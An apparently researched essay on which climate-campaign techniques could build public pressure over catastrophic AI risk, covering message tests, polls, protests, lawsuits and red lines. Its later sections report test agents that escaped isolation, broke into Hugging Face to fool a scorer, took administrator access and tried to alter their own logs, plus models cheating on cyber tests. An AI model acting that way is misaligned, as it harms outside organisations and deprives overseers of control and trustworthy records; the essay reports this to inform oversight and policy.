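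The technique needs a threshold that people believe in and can locate fairly precisely, and a specific action to take before reaching it. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk have a plausible point of no return, since people who lost control of a very capable system might be unable to regain it. But nobody knows how capable a system would have to be, and a company told only that the threshold lies somewhere ahead has the same reason to build a more capable system as the student has to keep an expensive chip. Barrett and Dannenberg's results also suggest that finding out how close the catastrophe is would be more useful than arguing over how bad it would be. Milinski's results suggest that when the risk seems low, people will pay for prevention only if it is cheap. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, 5%, is below the lowest he tested.

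When governments don't know where a threshold lies, they can agree on a line of their own and attach a penalty to it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in a country's interest whatever the exact state of the ozone layer. For AI, such a line could be a measurable ability that a company may not exceed until independent testers have examined the system. Campaigners could then set deadlines for decisions, such as a vote or a treaty conference, without naming a year for the catastrophe. They can ask for another vote if a parliament misses one, whereas opponents will quote a failed prediction of disaster by 2030 for years.

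## Which AI harms move people: message tests, polls and protests

Researchers have begun to test messages about AI directly, so campaigners no longer have to guess from climate experiments how people will react. In two tests, published in November 2025 and March 2026, human extinction came last among the harms that might prompt people to act. Harm to jobs and children did best in the American test, and environmental damage in the British one. Far more people have organised against data centres than against the risk of extinction. But British politicians have responded to warnings of extinction, and the tests may already be out of date, given polls from autumn 2026.

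### Why extinction may leave people unmoved

Scientists and company heads have warned publicly of extinction since 2023, yet no mass movement followed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, propose three psychological barriers to explain this:

- **Avoidance of mortality.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death cling harder to what they already believe, so they dismiss a message that everyone will die.
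- **Misjudged exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast a repeated doubling adds up, so a forecast in which AI improves faster and faster seems unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People engage most easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and the nearest most have come to an AI takeover is a film such as *The Terminator*.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects. The argument about mortality is probably the weakest. A large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of terror management theory's best-known experiments. People also seem able to think about extinction when the cause is familiar. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next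 100 years. Climate change came first (58%) and nuclear weapons second (42%), while only 9% named AI.

People have seen floods and photographs of Hiroshima, but they have no similar reference point for harm from AI, which explains that gap better. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same point to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion although such a war had never happened. Many people alive in 1983 remembered bombed cities.

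### Choosing between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues then surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scored zero if people picked it as most likely and least likely equally often.

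Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. According to the abstract, existential risk ranked lowest "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because people have to choose between messages, the method separates ones they might all have rated highly on an ordinary scale. But some theme has to come last, even if every message would persuade people, and without a control group the test can't show how any message compares with no message. With only three messages, one bad line can also skew a theme's score. A line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged zero. A clumsy sentence could have lowered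 the score for existential risk in the same way.

On the ladder of outcomes, the test measured people's guesses about whether they would take action that required effort or sacrifice. Such guesses can be wrong, as they were in Extinction Rebellion's Facebook trial. The result for jobs is particularly open to doubt because people in focus groups on AI cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

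All the researchers work for organisations with an interest in public campaigns. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their colleagues are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They gain if donors believe that AI safety needs better communication. They have less obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly, since they take that risk seriously.

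### The British trial and a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring what people do. In March 2026 it published a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms. The lab then compared how willing the groups were to act and invited participants to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

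It summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index seems to rank the harms against one another, in which case 100 means that environmental harms did best, not that everyone who read about them was ready to act. A wide gap on such an index can come from a small difference in what people said. In an invented example, willingness to act averages 50 out of 100 among people who read nothing about AI and 54 after the best message. If the index counts 50 as zero and 54 as 100, a message that produced an average of 50.56 would score

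(50.56 − 50) ÷ (54 − 50) = 0.14, or 14 out of 100,

although it was less than four points behind the best.

Over a quarter of participants signed the petition, a real but easy action. That total includes readers of every message, so it doesn't show that the environmental message produced more signatures than the others. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects, the lab planned eight groups. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, and two groups' signature rates could differ by up to about six percentage points by chance alone. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

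The harm that worries people most may not be the one that gets them to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons caused the greatest concern about AI in Social Change Lab's research. The network infers that weapons are the most likely cause of protest, but environmental harms ranked first for action on the lab's own index. Perhaps people see more they can do about a data centre than about an autonomous weapon.

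*Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a later trial by the same lab, found a similar split between attitudes and action. Among 3,493 British adults, all five approaches tested increased support for protest rights. Only one, which gave examples of protests that had worked, led more people to click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points. It also had the smallest effect on attitudes. Messages about extinction may do badly partly because readers can't see how their signature would prevent it. If so, a better example of success might help more than a less frightening subject.

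### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as harmful now or as beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

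These experiments measured worry, the second rung of the ladder, right after people had read a few headlines. They are good evidence that one fear doesn't displace another in readers' minds, but they can't show whether campaigns compete for donations, reporters' time or space in a bill.

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People often overstate how much an article changed their minds, so the true effect is probably smaller. The result is compatible with Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, because a message that ranks last of six can still be more persuasive than no message.

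Warnings about the future may also work better when they include a victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with stories about identifiable people harmed by AI. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. The result suggests that a harm that hasn't happened yet can still be compelling if people can picture someone suffering it. It may not carry over to a loss of human control, though, because a nerve agent is a familiar weapon.

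### Data centres and electricity bills

The largest protests connected with AI are against data centres. By mid-2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them, over twice as many as at the start of the year. By one count, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their homes. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures stopped a project.

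These campaigns have often reached the top rung of the ladder, a decision that binds the company. They have advantages that climate campaigners spent decades looking for: noise next door, a named company and a local council vote on a known date. These advantages make the campaigns a poor measure of how much people care about AI in general. Residents mostly object to higher power bills, lost water and spoiled land, and many would presumably object to a steelworks for the same reasons.

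Companies can also address these complaints without slowing AI down. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs of its data centres, and that most of the big technology companies then signed a similar pledge. Blocking a project delays AI development only if the company can't soon find the same computing power elsewhere.

### After Adam Raine's death

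Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches before and after the story broke. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through leading AI scientists' 2023 statement on extinction risk and the first international summit on AI safety. They rose suddenly in late August 2025, along with searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly, apparently as a by-product of the same news.

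Searches are weak evidence of concern, as Trippenbach and colleagues accept, because they rise and fall with the news. The timing is still striking, and lawmakers and companies acted on the issue. In autumn 2025, California passed the first US state law on companion chatbots, which requires their makers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

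A death linked to a chatbot has a vulnerable victim and a short causal chain, both of which Keck and Sikkink found in effective campaigns. It also moves people who have no teenager at home. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, the message about children ranked second among non-parents, and people over 65 responded especially strongly. But the changes so far mostly concern what a chatbot tells a distressed user, or who may use it. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns on present harms could stall at measures such as age limits.

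### From 300 marchers to about 1,000

Protests in London have been small but are growing. In summer 2025 a protest by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced systems, drew a few dozen people. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people were there at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) lists the organisers' demands, including citizens' assemblies with binding powers and a global pause on frontier research.

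Few of those 300 seem to have come only because they were worried about extinction. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres and water, and met illustrators who were angry that AI companies had used their work. One marcher named extinction as his main worry, and added that he was "not a luddite".

The two marches at the end of the year had more distinct messages. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that about 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally on 21 November to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. On 5 December, hundreds marched to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, in a protest organised by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion. In *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug complains of misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, and asks for regulation and more democratic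 oversight.

On those figures, the group best known for warning of extinction drew the larger crowd, the opposite of what the message tests would predict. This is weak evidence, because the figures are rough and turnout depends on organisation as well as the message. Even 1,000 people is a tiny number compared with the climate strikes of 2019. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that such groups are weak partly because donors neglected them. Gates used to run one of these groups and was appealing for money, but the explanation is plausible, since unpaid volunteers can't easily organise a large protest, whatever its message.

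Fear of AI has led a few people to make much greater sacrifices. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from California, helped organise a blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes her as the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Joining a boycott takes much less commitment. Euronews (2026) reports that a campaign to abandon ChatGPT surged after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February, which fits Social Change Lab's finding that weapons cause the most concern.

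### Extinction as a message to politicians

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, took that message directly to the British Parliament. With a team of three, it persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. A half-hour meeting gives an MP time to understand an unfamiliar argument, whereas each message in the American test was about a line long. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that politicians also have a personal reason to listen, because they particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about and could have prevented.

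Signing a statement commits an MP to very little, and Britain still has no dedicated AI law. On the ladder, signing counts as policy support, though MPs could pass such a law themselves. Public opposition doesn't seem to be holding them back. In a 2026 survey reported in *UK Compass*, 85% of the British public wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and people who favoured regulation were more likely to vote than those who did not.

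### Have events overtaken the tests?

Both message tests came before the events that made catastrophic AI risk front-page news. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. That month, 73% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was too slow. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

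These polls don't show how much opinion moved. Trippenbach and colleagues had already cited surveys in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions and countries differed, so the difference between 60% and 73% could come from the wording alone. Pollsters also mentioned the danger before asking about it. Rethink Priorities' 9% came from a question that required people to think of AI without being prompted, and nobody seems to have repeated it since the summer.

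People also still worry about present harms. A King's College London survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about the economic effects of job losses caused by AI, and that one in five expected those losses to lead to civil unrest, according to Euronews. If every fear has grown, extinction could still rank last among them. Wiblin, who wants more public pressure over catastrophic risk, thinks most people agree AI is moving dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as extremely important. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, AI likewise ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

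The autumn polls are therefore good evidence that worry is widespread, but they don't contradict the tests, which were about action. They also weaken the claim that ordinary people can't take extinction seriously. Researchers should repeat both tests, because the lack of personal reference may matter less now that AI agents have escaped their developers' control in real life.

### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

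The main evidence against leading with catastrophic risk is the message tests and the much greater success of local campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with jobs and children, then directing the pressure towards measures that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They compare this with the environmental movement, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They admit that the pressure won't shift to those measures by itself.

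Some people who fear a catastrophe doubt that such an alliance will form at all. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, predicts that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the alliance, citing the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to produce misguided proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that experts underestimate how well the public can follow a complicated subject.

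The best argument for leading with extinction is that a campaign about jobs may win only money for retraining, and one about electricity bills may win only cheaper electricity, much as a campaign for clean air may win only filters. Campaigners who talk about children but mainly fear extinction also risk looking dishonest when they are found out. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings of catastrophe did not make people care less about present harms, which removes one of the main objections to leading with extinction.

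The evidence favours stating the fear of extinction directly to politicians and officials, but beginning with a harm people recognise when addressing the wider public, provided the campaign is open about its larger worry and names a measure that addresses both. Some groups already work together on these terms. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, has the support of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation, as well as trade unions and religious organisations.

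Trippenbach and colleagues tested each theme separately, so their results can't show whether a message that begins with a death linked to a chatbot and ends with extinction would keep the readers it attracts. A campaign could test this before its next march by showing different adverts to randomly chosen people, as Extinction Rebellion did, and then counting who turns up.

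## Which climate techniques can work for advanced AI risk

Most of the climate techniques relied on harm that had already happened, and no AI catastrophe has. Some could still work if campaigners find a present harm with the same cause as the catastrophe they fear, and ask for a remedy that reduces both. The eight techniques compare as follows:

| Technique | What it needs | Does catastrophic AI risk supply it? | Nearest AI counterpart |
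|---|---|---|---|
| Making the harm feel near | Effects people recognise in their own lives | Barely: incidents have happened, but to few people | A letter to a future person |
| Photographs | Something visible that has happened | No | Staged scenes, or stark figures from an incident |
| Event attribution | An event, a long record and a trusted model | No, only smaller incidents | Investigation of an incident from its logs |
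| Lawsuits | A particular injury, a defendant and a remedy | A defendant, but no injured person | State lawsuits over unsafe testing |
| Island diplomacy | States that are more exposed and less to blame than others | No, because everyone is exposed | Countries with no frontier developer |
| Youth strikes | Speakers who will suffer what their audience escapes | Only if the catastrophe is decades away | Youth AI groups |
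| Health messages | A present harm whose remedy also reduces the future one | Rarely | Safety tests that cover both |
| Tipping points and deadlines | A threshold people can locate, and something to do before it | A threshold nobody can locate | Capability limits and red lines |

### A shared cause and a shared remedy

A heatwave this summer and a worse one in 2060 have the same cause, so people who cut emissions because of the first also make the second less severe. A data centre's noise, by contrast, comes largely from its cooling equipment, so fitting quieter fans would not change how likely the AI running inside is to escape human control.

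*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, argues that misinformation, job loss and a machine takeover all come from more capable AI, much as drought, heat and rising seas all come from greenhouse gases. It therefore recommends one broad movement against all of AI's harms.

A developer can often remove one harm from an AI system while making the system more capable. By contrast, the only way to reduce summer heat while leaving greenhouse gases in the air is to block some sunlight. For AI harms, the remedy therefore matters as much as the cause.

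Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control (capability, propensity and access) make the test more exact. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first has a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 if the first holds, and the third 0.25 if both do:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%.

Fixing a present harm makes this kind of catastrophe less likely only if it lowers at least one of the three numbers, and quieter fans don't lower any of them.

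### Jobs and chatbots

Job loss from AI and the risk of losing control of it partly share a cause. Companies replace workers with AI when it can do the work with little supervision, and the same ability would make a system harder to control. But the usual remedies for job loss, retraining and unemployment pay, help the worker without changing any of the three numbers. Halting work on more capable systems would hold down the first number but do little for people whose jobs today's systems can already do.

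*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) links job loss more closely to catastrophe. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work and taxes, and would have less reason to do so once AI did the work. Humans could then lose control without any machine rebelling, and mass job loss would be an early stage of the catastrophe. If that is right, campaigners need to ask how people could keep power over institutions that no longer need their labour, and few campaigns about jobs make demands of that kind.

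Deaths linked to chatbots fit the test less well than they first appear to. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a study in which Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. OpenAI's older GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide 2% of the time, while the newest models from leading developers never did. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. Platformer partly credits lawsuits for the improvement, which is plausible, but the study compared models and couldn't show why companies changed them.

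The companies fixed much of this problem while their systems became more capable. But according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of two models involved in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. So a model can be much safer for a suicidal teenager and still take part in an attack on another company.

The two failures may share a deeper cause. Developers train systems on what they can measure, such as users' approval or a test score, and the systems learn to pursue the measure. Addressing that cause might help with both failures, but a company facing a lawsuit over a death has a strong incentive to choose a quicker fix.

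### The agents that left their test

An AI agent that acts outside its test environment comes closest to passing. Developers of the most advanced systems fear losing control of agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended and hide what they are doing. Agents at OpenAI did both on a small scale in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July, after other agents had gained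 administrator access to one of its own computer clusters.

Most of what outsiders know comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in late August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety lab, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that the agents already had a way to get the answers to the test, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. Most of the agents that broke in did so to learn how to fool the scorer, which didn't actually make that check. This corrected the accepted account, which was Hugging Face's belief that the agents were after the answers. The investigators also found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

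METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigation did not cover the agents' later access to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers had too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

Some people suspected the incident was a publicity stunt. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that OpenAI had instructed the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so it was partly doing as it was told. But OpenAI had not told it to attack a real company or tamper with the records of what it did, and some agents tried both. OpenAI's instruction does mean the incident can't establish how often agents would behave like this during ordinary work.

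The incident provides evidence on all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions, but some remedies affect more of them than others. OpenAI promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. If these measures halved the illustrative figure for access, from 0.25 to 0.125, the total risk would also halve, to 2.5%. But they wouldn't make the agents less inclined to deceive, and a more capable system might get past them. Removing the impossible tasks would take even less effort but would also help less, since future agents will face impossible tasks outside a test.

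### From warning shot to lawsuit

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, which it later called a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*. Two days after the disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (2026). The sponsors probably had much of it ready before the disclosure, because two days is very little time to write a bill.

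Campaigners used the incident to argue that containment needed outside supervision. One coalition asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026) told Congress not to treat the break-in as "an isolated anomaly". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the break-in when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

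None of this had produced a federal law by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met. The largest immediate effect came from OpenAI, which said on 26 August that its biggest planned training run remained on hold. The pause may have slowed frontier development more than any petition, but the company can restart the run when it likes.

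The website *The Hugging Face Incident* tried to use numbers the way climate campaigners used photographs. It reports that 1,200 agents "broke out", 700 hacked a company, three considered warning humans and none did. This is memorable and mostly accurate, but the 1,200 includes every agent involved in any way, even those that only exchanged messages. The true figure of 700 is alarming enough, and a sceptic could use the claim about 1,200 to discredit the site, as others used the caption on SeaLegacy's starving bear.

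California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a whole community. Kivalina and Boulder also sued for public nuisance. This claim fits a danger to everyone unusually well, because a state can bring it on the public's behalf without finding one person whose injury differs from everyone else's.

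A private group had more trouble showing an injury. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September and said that the incident had harmed it by making it divert resources to educating officials and the public (Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*). The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in 2024, when it held that an organisation can't create standing in the federal courts through its own spending. California's state courts have been more receptive. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

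California's case also depends partly on disclosure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each undisclosed incident once, the penalty would be roughly

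53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations in other ways that produce a much larger sum, and the state also wants profits from the alleged violations. The most useful remedy for reducing catastrophic risk would be a court order to change how OpenAI tests its systems.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to California's lawsuit by saying the state was singling the company out for a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument may help OpenAI in court, and RWE made a similar one in its own case when it pointed to everyone else's emissions. But it also helps campaigners politically, because they want people to see the problem as general rather than as one company's mistake.

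### What logs can prove

Investigators of an AI incident can establish some causes more directly than climate scientists can. Hugging Face kept logs of activity on its systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff reconstructed the timeline in hours. Investigators did not have to estimate how many such break-ins would have happened without OpenAI's agents. METR could also read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

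Establishing why the agents were inclined to behave this way is harder. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones for the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or check them. They would again need a counterfactual, such as the same test run on a model trained differently. Unlike climate scientists, who can't rerun the Earth without emissions, they could make this comparison directly, but only if the company gave them the models and the computing power.

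Logs are much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the break-in and found three incidents in which its models had intruded on real companies, a rate of about 0.002%. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own test, or about 8%. The tests differed too much to combine these figures into a general rate, and we can't infer from either how often an intrusion would lead to a permanent loss of control.

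Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a well-informed judgement about how much further agents would have to go. A campaigner who quoted it as a 50% chance of takeover would be making up a number that no model supports.

Attribution scientists can also trust their records more than AI investigators can, because a heatwave can't alter temperature data. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions, though they mostly failed. If later systems succeed, investigators will lose the evidence when they most need it, so logs that an agent can't edit are worth demanding now.

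### Young people, victims and insiders

The best-known youth AI group began by campaigning against a present harm. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in California in 2020, at age 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. The group, now called Encode, later took up catastrophic risk. It sponsored a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and another that became law in 2025. That law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

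Encode reached the top of the ladder of outcomes without mass street protests. Its members' youth attracted attention, but the law resulted from years of work with legislators. Encode's record therefore supports organising young people more than it supports presenting them as the main victims.

No state is especially exposed to advanced AI risk in the way island states are to climate change, so the closest equivalent to a frontline community may be the organisations whose systems AI agents have entered. 80,000 Hours lists a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site among them. These organisations have suffered a specific harm, and they didn't agree to take part in a test.

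These victims may not want what safety campaigners want. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because American models refused to analyse the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions, whereas many safety campaigners think unrestricted models add to the danger. Nvidia, which has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer judged the alliance to be mostly a lobbying effort.

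Islanders have a claim to be heard on climate change because they are exposed to harm they didn't cause. People who build frontier AI help create the danger and profit from it, but others listen to them because of what they know. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Oil companies never produced such a letter, and *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* counts the AI industry's willingness to discuss the danger as one reason AI may be easier to deal with than climate change.

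The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which makes the letter easy to distrust. Kahn and Forlini note that many people see such warnings as marketing, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to get rules that only large companies could meet. An insider who resigns is harder to dismiss on those grounds, particularly one who gives something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

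Resigning proves that someone is sincere but doesn't prove that they are right. Colleagues with the same information stay, and confidentiality may prevent those who leave from showing their evidence. Former employees' testimony is most useful when it helps outside investigators decide where to look, as an account of an undisclosed incident would.

### Drawing a line before the threshold

Writers who compare climate change with AI tend to be wary of thresholds. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a longtime climate campaigner, criticizes the way people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, and finds the same mistake in arguments about the date when AI will match humans. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* agrees that most AI harms grow gradually, but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Since nobody knows where that point is, it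 concludes that any specific limit will be arbitrary.

An arbitrary limit can still be useful, but governments need to be able to tell when a developer has passed it. Regulators can count the computing power used in training, and California's 2025 law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. Testing the system directly is better in principle, but in a recent study of cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, so a low score might not mean that a system is weak.

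Breaches of red lines on conduct are easier to observe than breaches of capability limits. A rule that no developer may let its agents enter outside systems without permission doesn't require anyone to estimate how close a catastrophe is, and the events of July would clearly have broken it. But unlike a capability limit, such a rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong. It works only if the early breaches are survivable, so campaigners need capability limits as well.

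In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They sensibly gave governments a deadline for a decision instead of predicting when a disaster would happen, though governments seem likely to miss that deadline.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The two essays also disagree about how much time campaigners have. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advises them to build organisations patiently over decades, as the climate movement did. It expected AI's serious risks in the middle and long run, though it acknowledged that AI would probably move faster than climate change. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies. 80,000 Hours thinks that a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

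If that is roughly right, several climate techniques are too slow. Island states needed seven years to get 1.5°C into a treaty, Lliuya's case took almost ten, and Boulder's has gone more than eight without a trial. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in, but a final judgment could take years. The need for speed favours techniques that can change a developer's behaviour before a lawsuit or treaty negotiation ends, such as an injunction, a regulator's order or the threat of liability.

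A second objection is that people can measure warming but disagree about AI's capabilities and especially its risks. This disagreement weakens any technique that relies on an agreed number, above all attribution. It matters less for rules about conduct, because a company can break them whether or not experts agree on the odds of extinction. Progress is also hard to show. Climate campaigners can point to a new wind farm, but a year without an AI catastrophe isn't news and doesn't prove that anyone prevented one.

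Climate change also caused many smaller disasters before its worst effects, so campaigners who failed after one flood could try again after the next. If an AI system took control, there might be no second chance. This is the most serious difference, although the break-in shows that partial failures can come first. There is no guarantee that more will occur or that humans will notice them.

Solar power became cheaper than coal, so people with no interest in the climate now buy it. According to the earlier essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to outsell unsafe AI in the same way. That may be too pessimistic. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and customers don't want an agent like that either. But customer demand won't prevent all unsafe behaviour, because customers won't notice if a model behaves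 well for them and badly inside the company that built it.

*Notes from the other existential risk* adds that restraint is harder to sell for AI because AI promises benefits, such as curing cancer, that nobody ever claimed for fossil fuels. According to the essay, AI has far fewer contributors than climate change, but their number could grow, so people should prepare for harmful AI while trying to prevent it. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, which the essay argues was a mistake. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would limit the damage from a rogue agent, but they couldn't replace control over a system able to defeat those defenses.

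### What campaigners could catch from the climate movement

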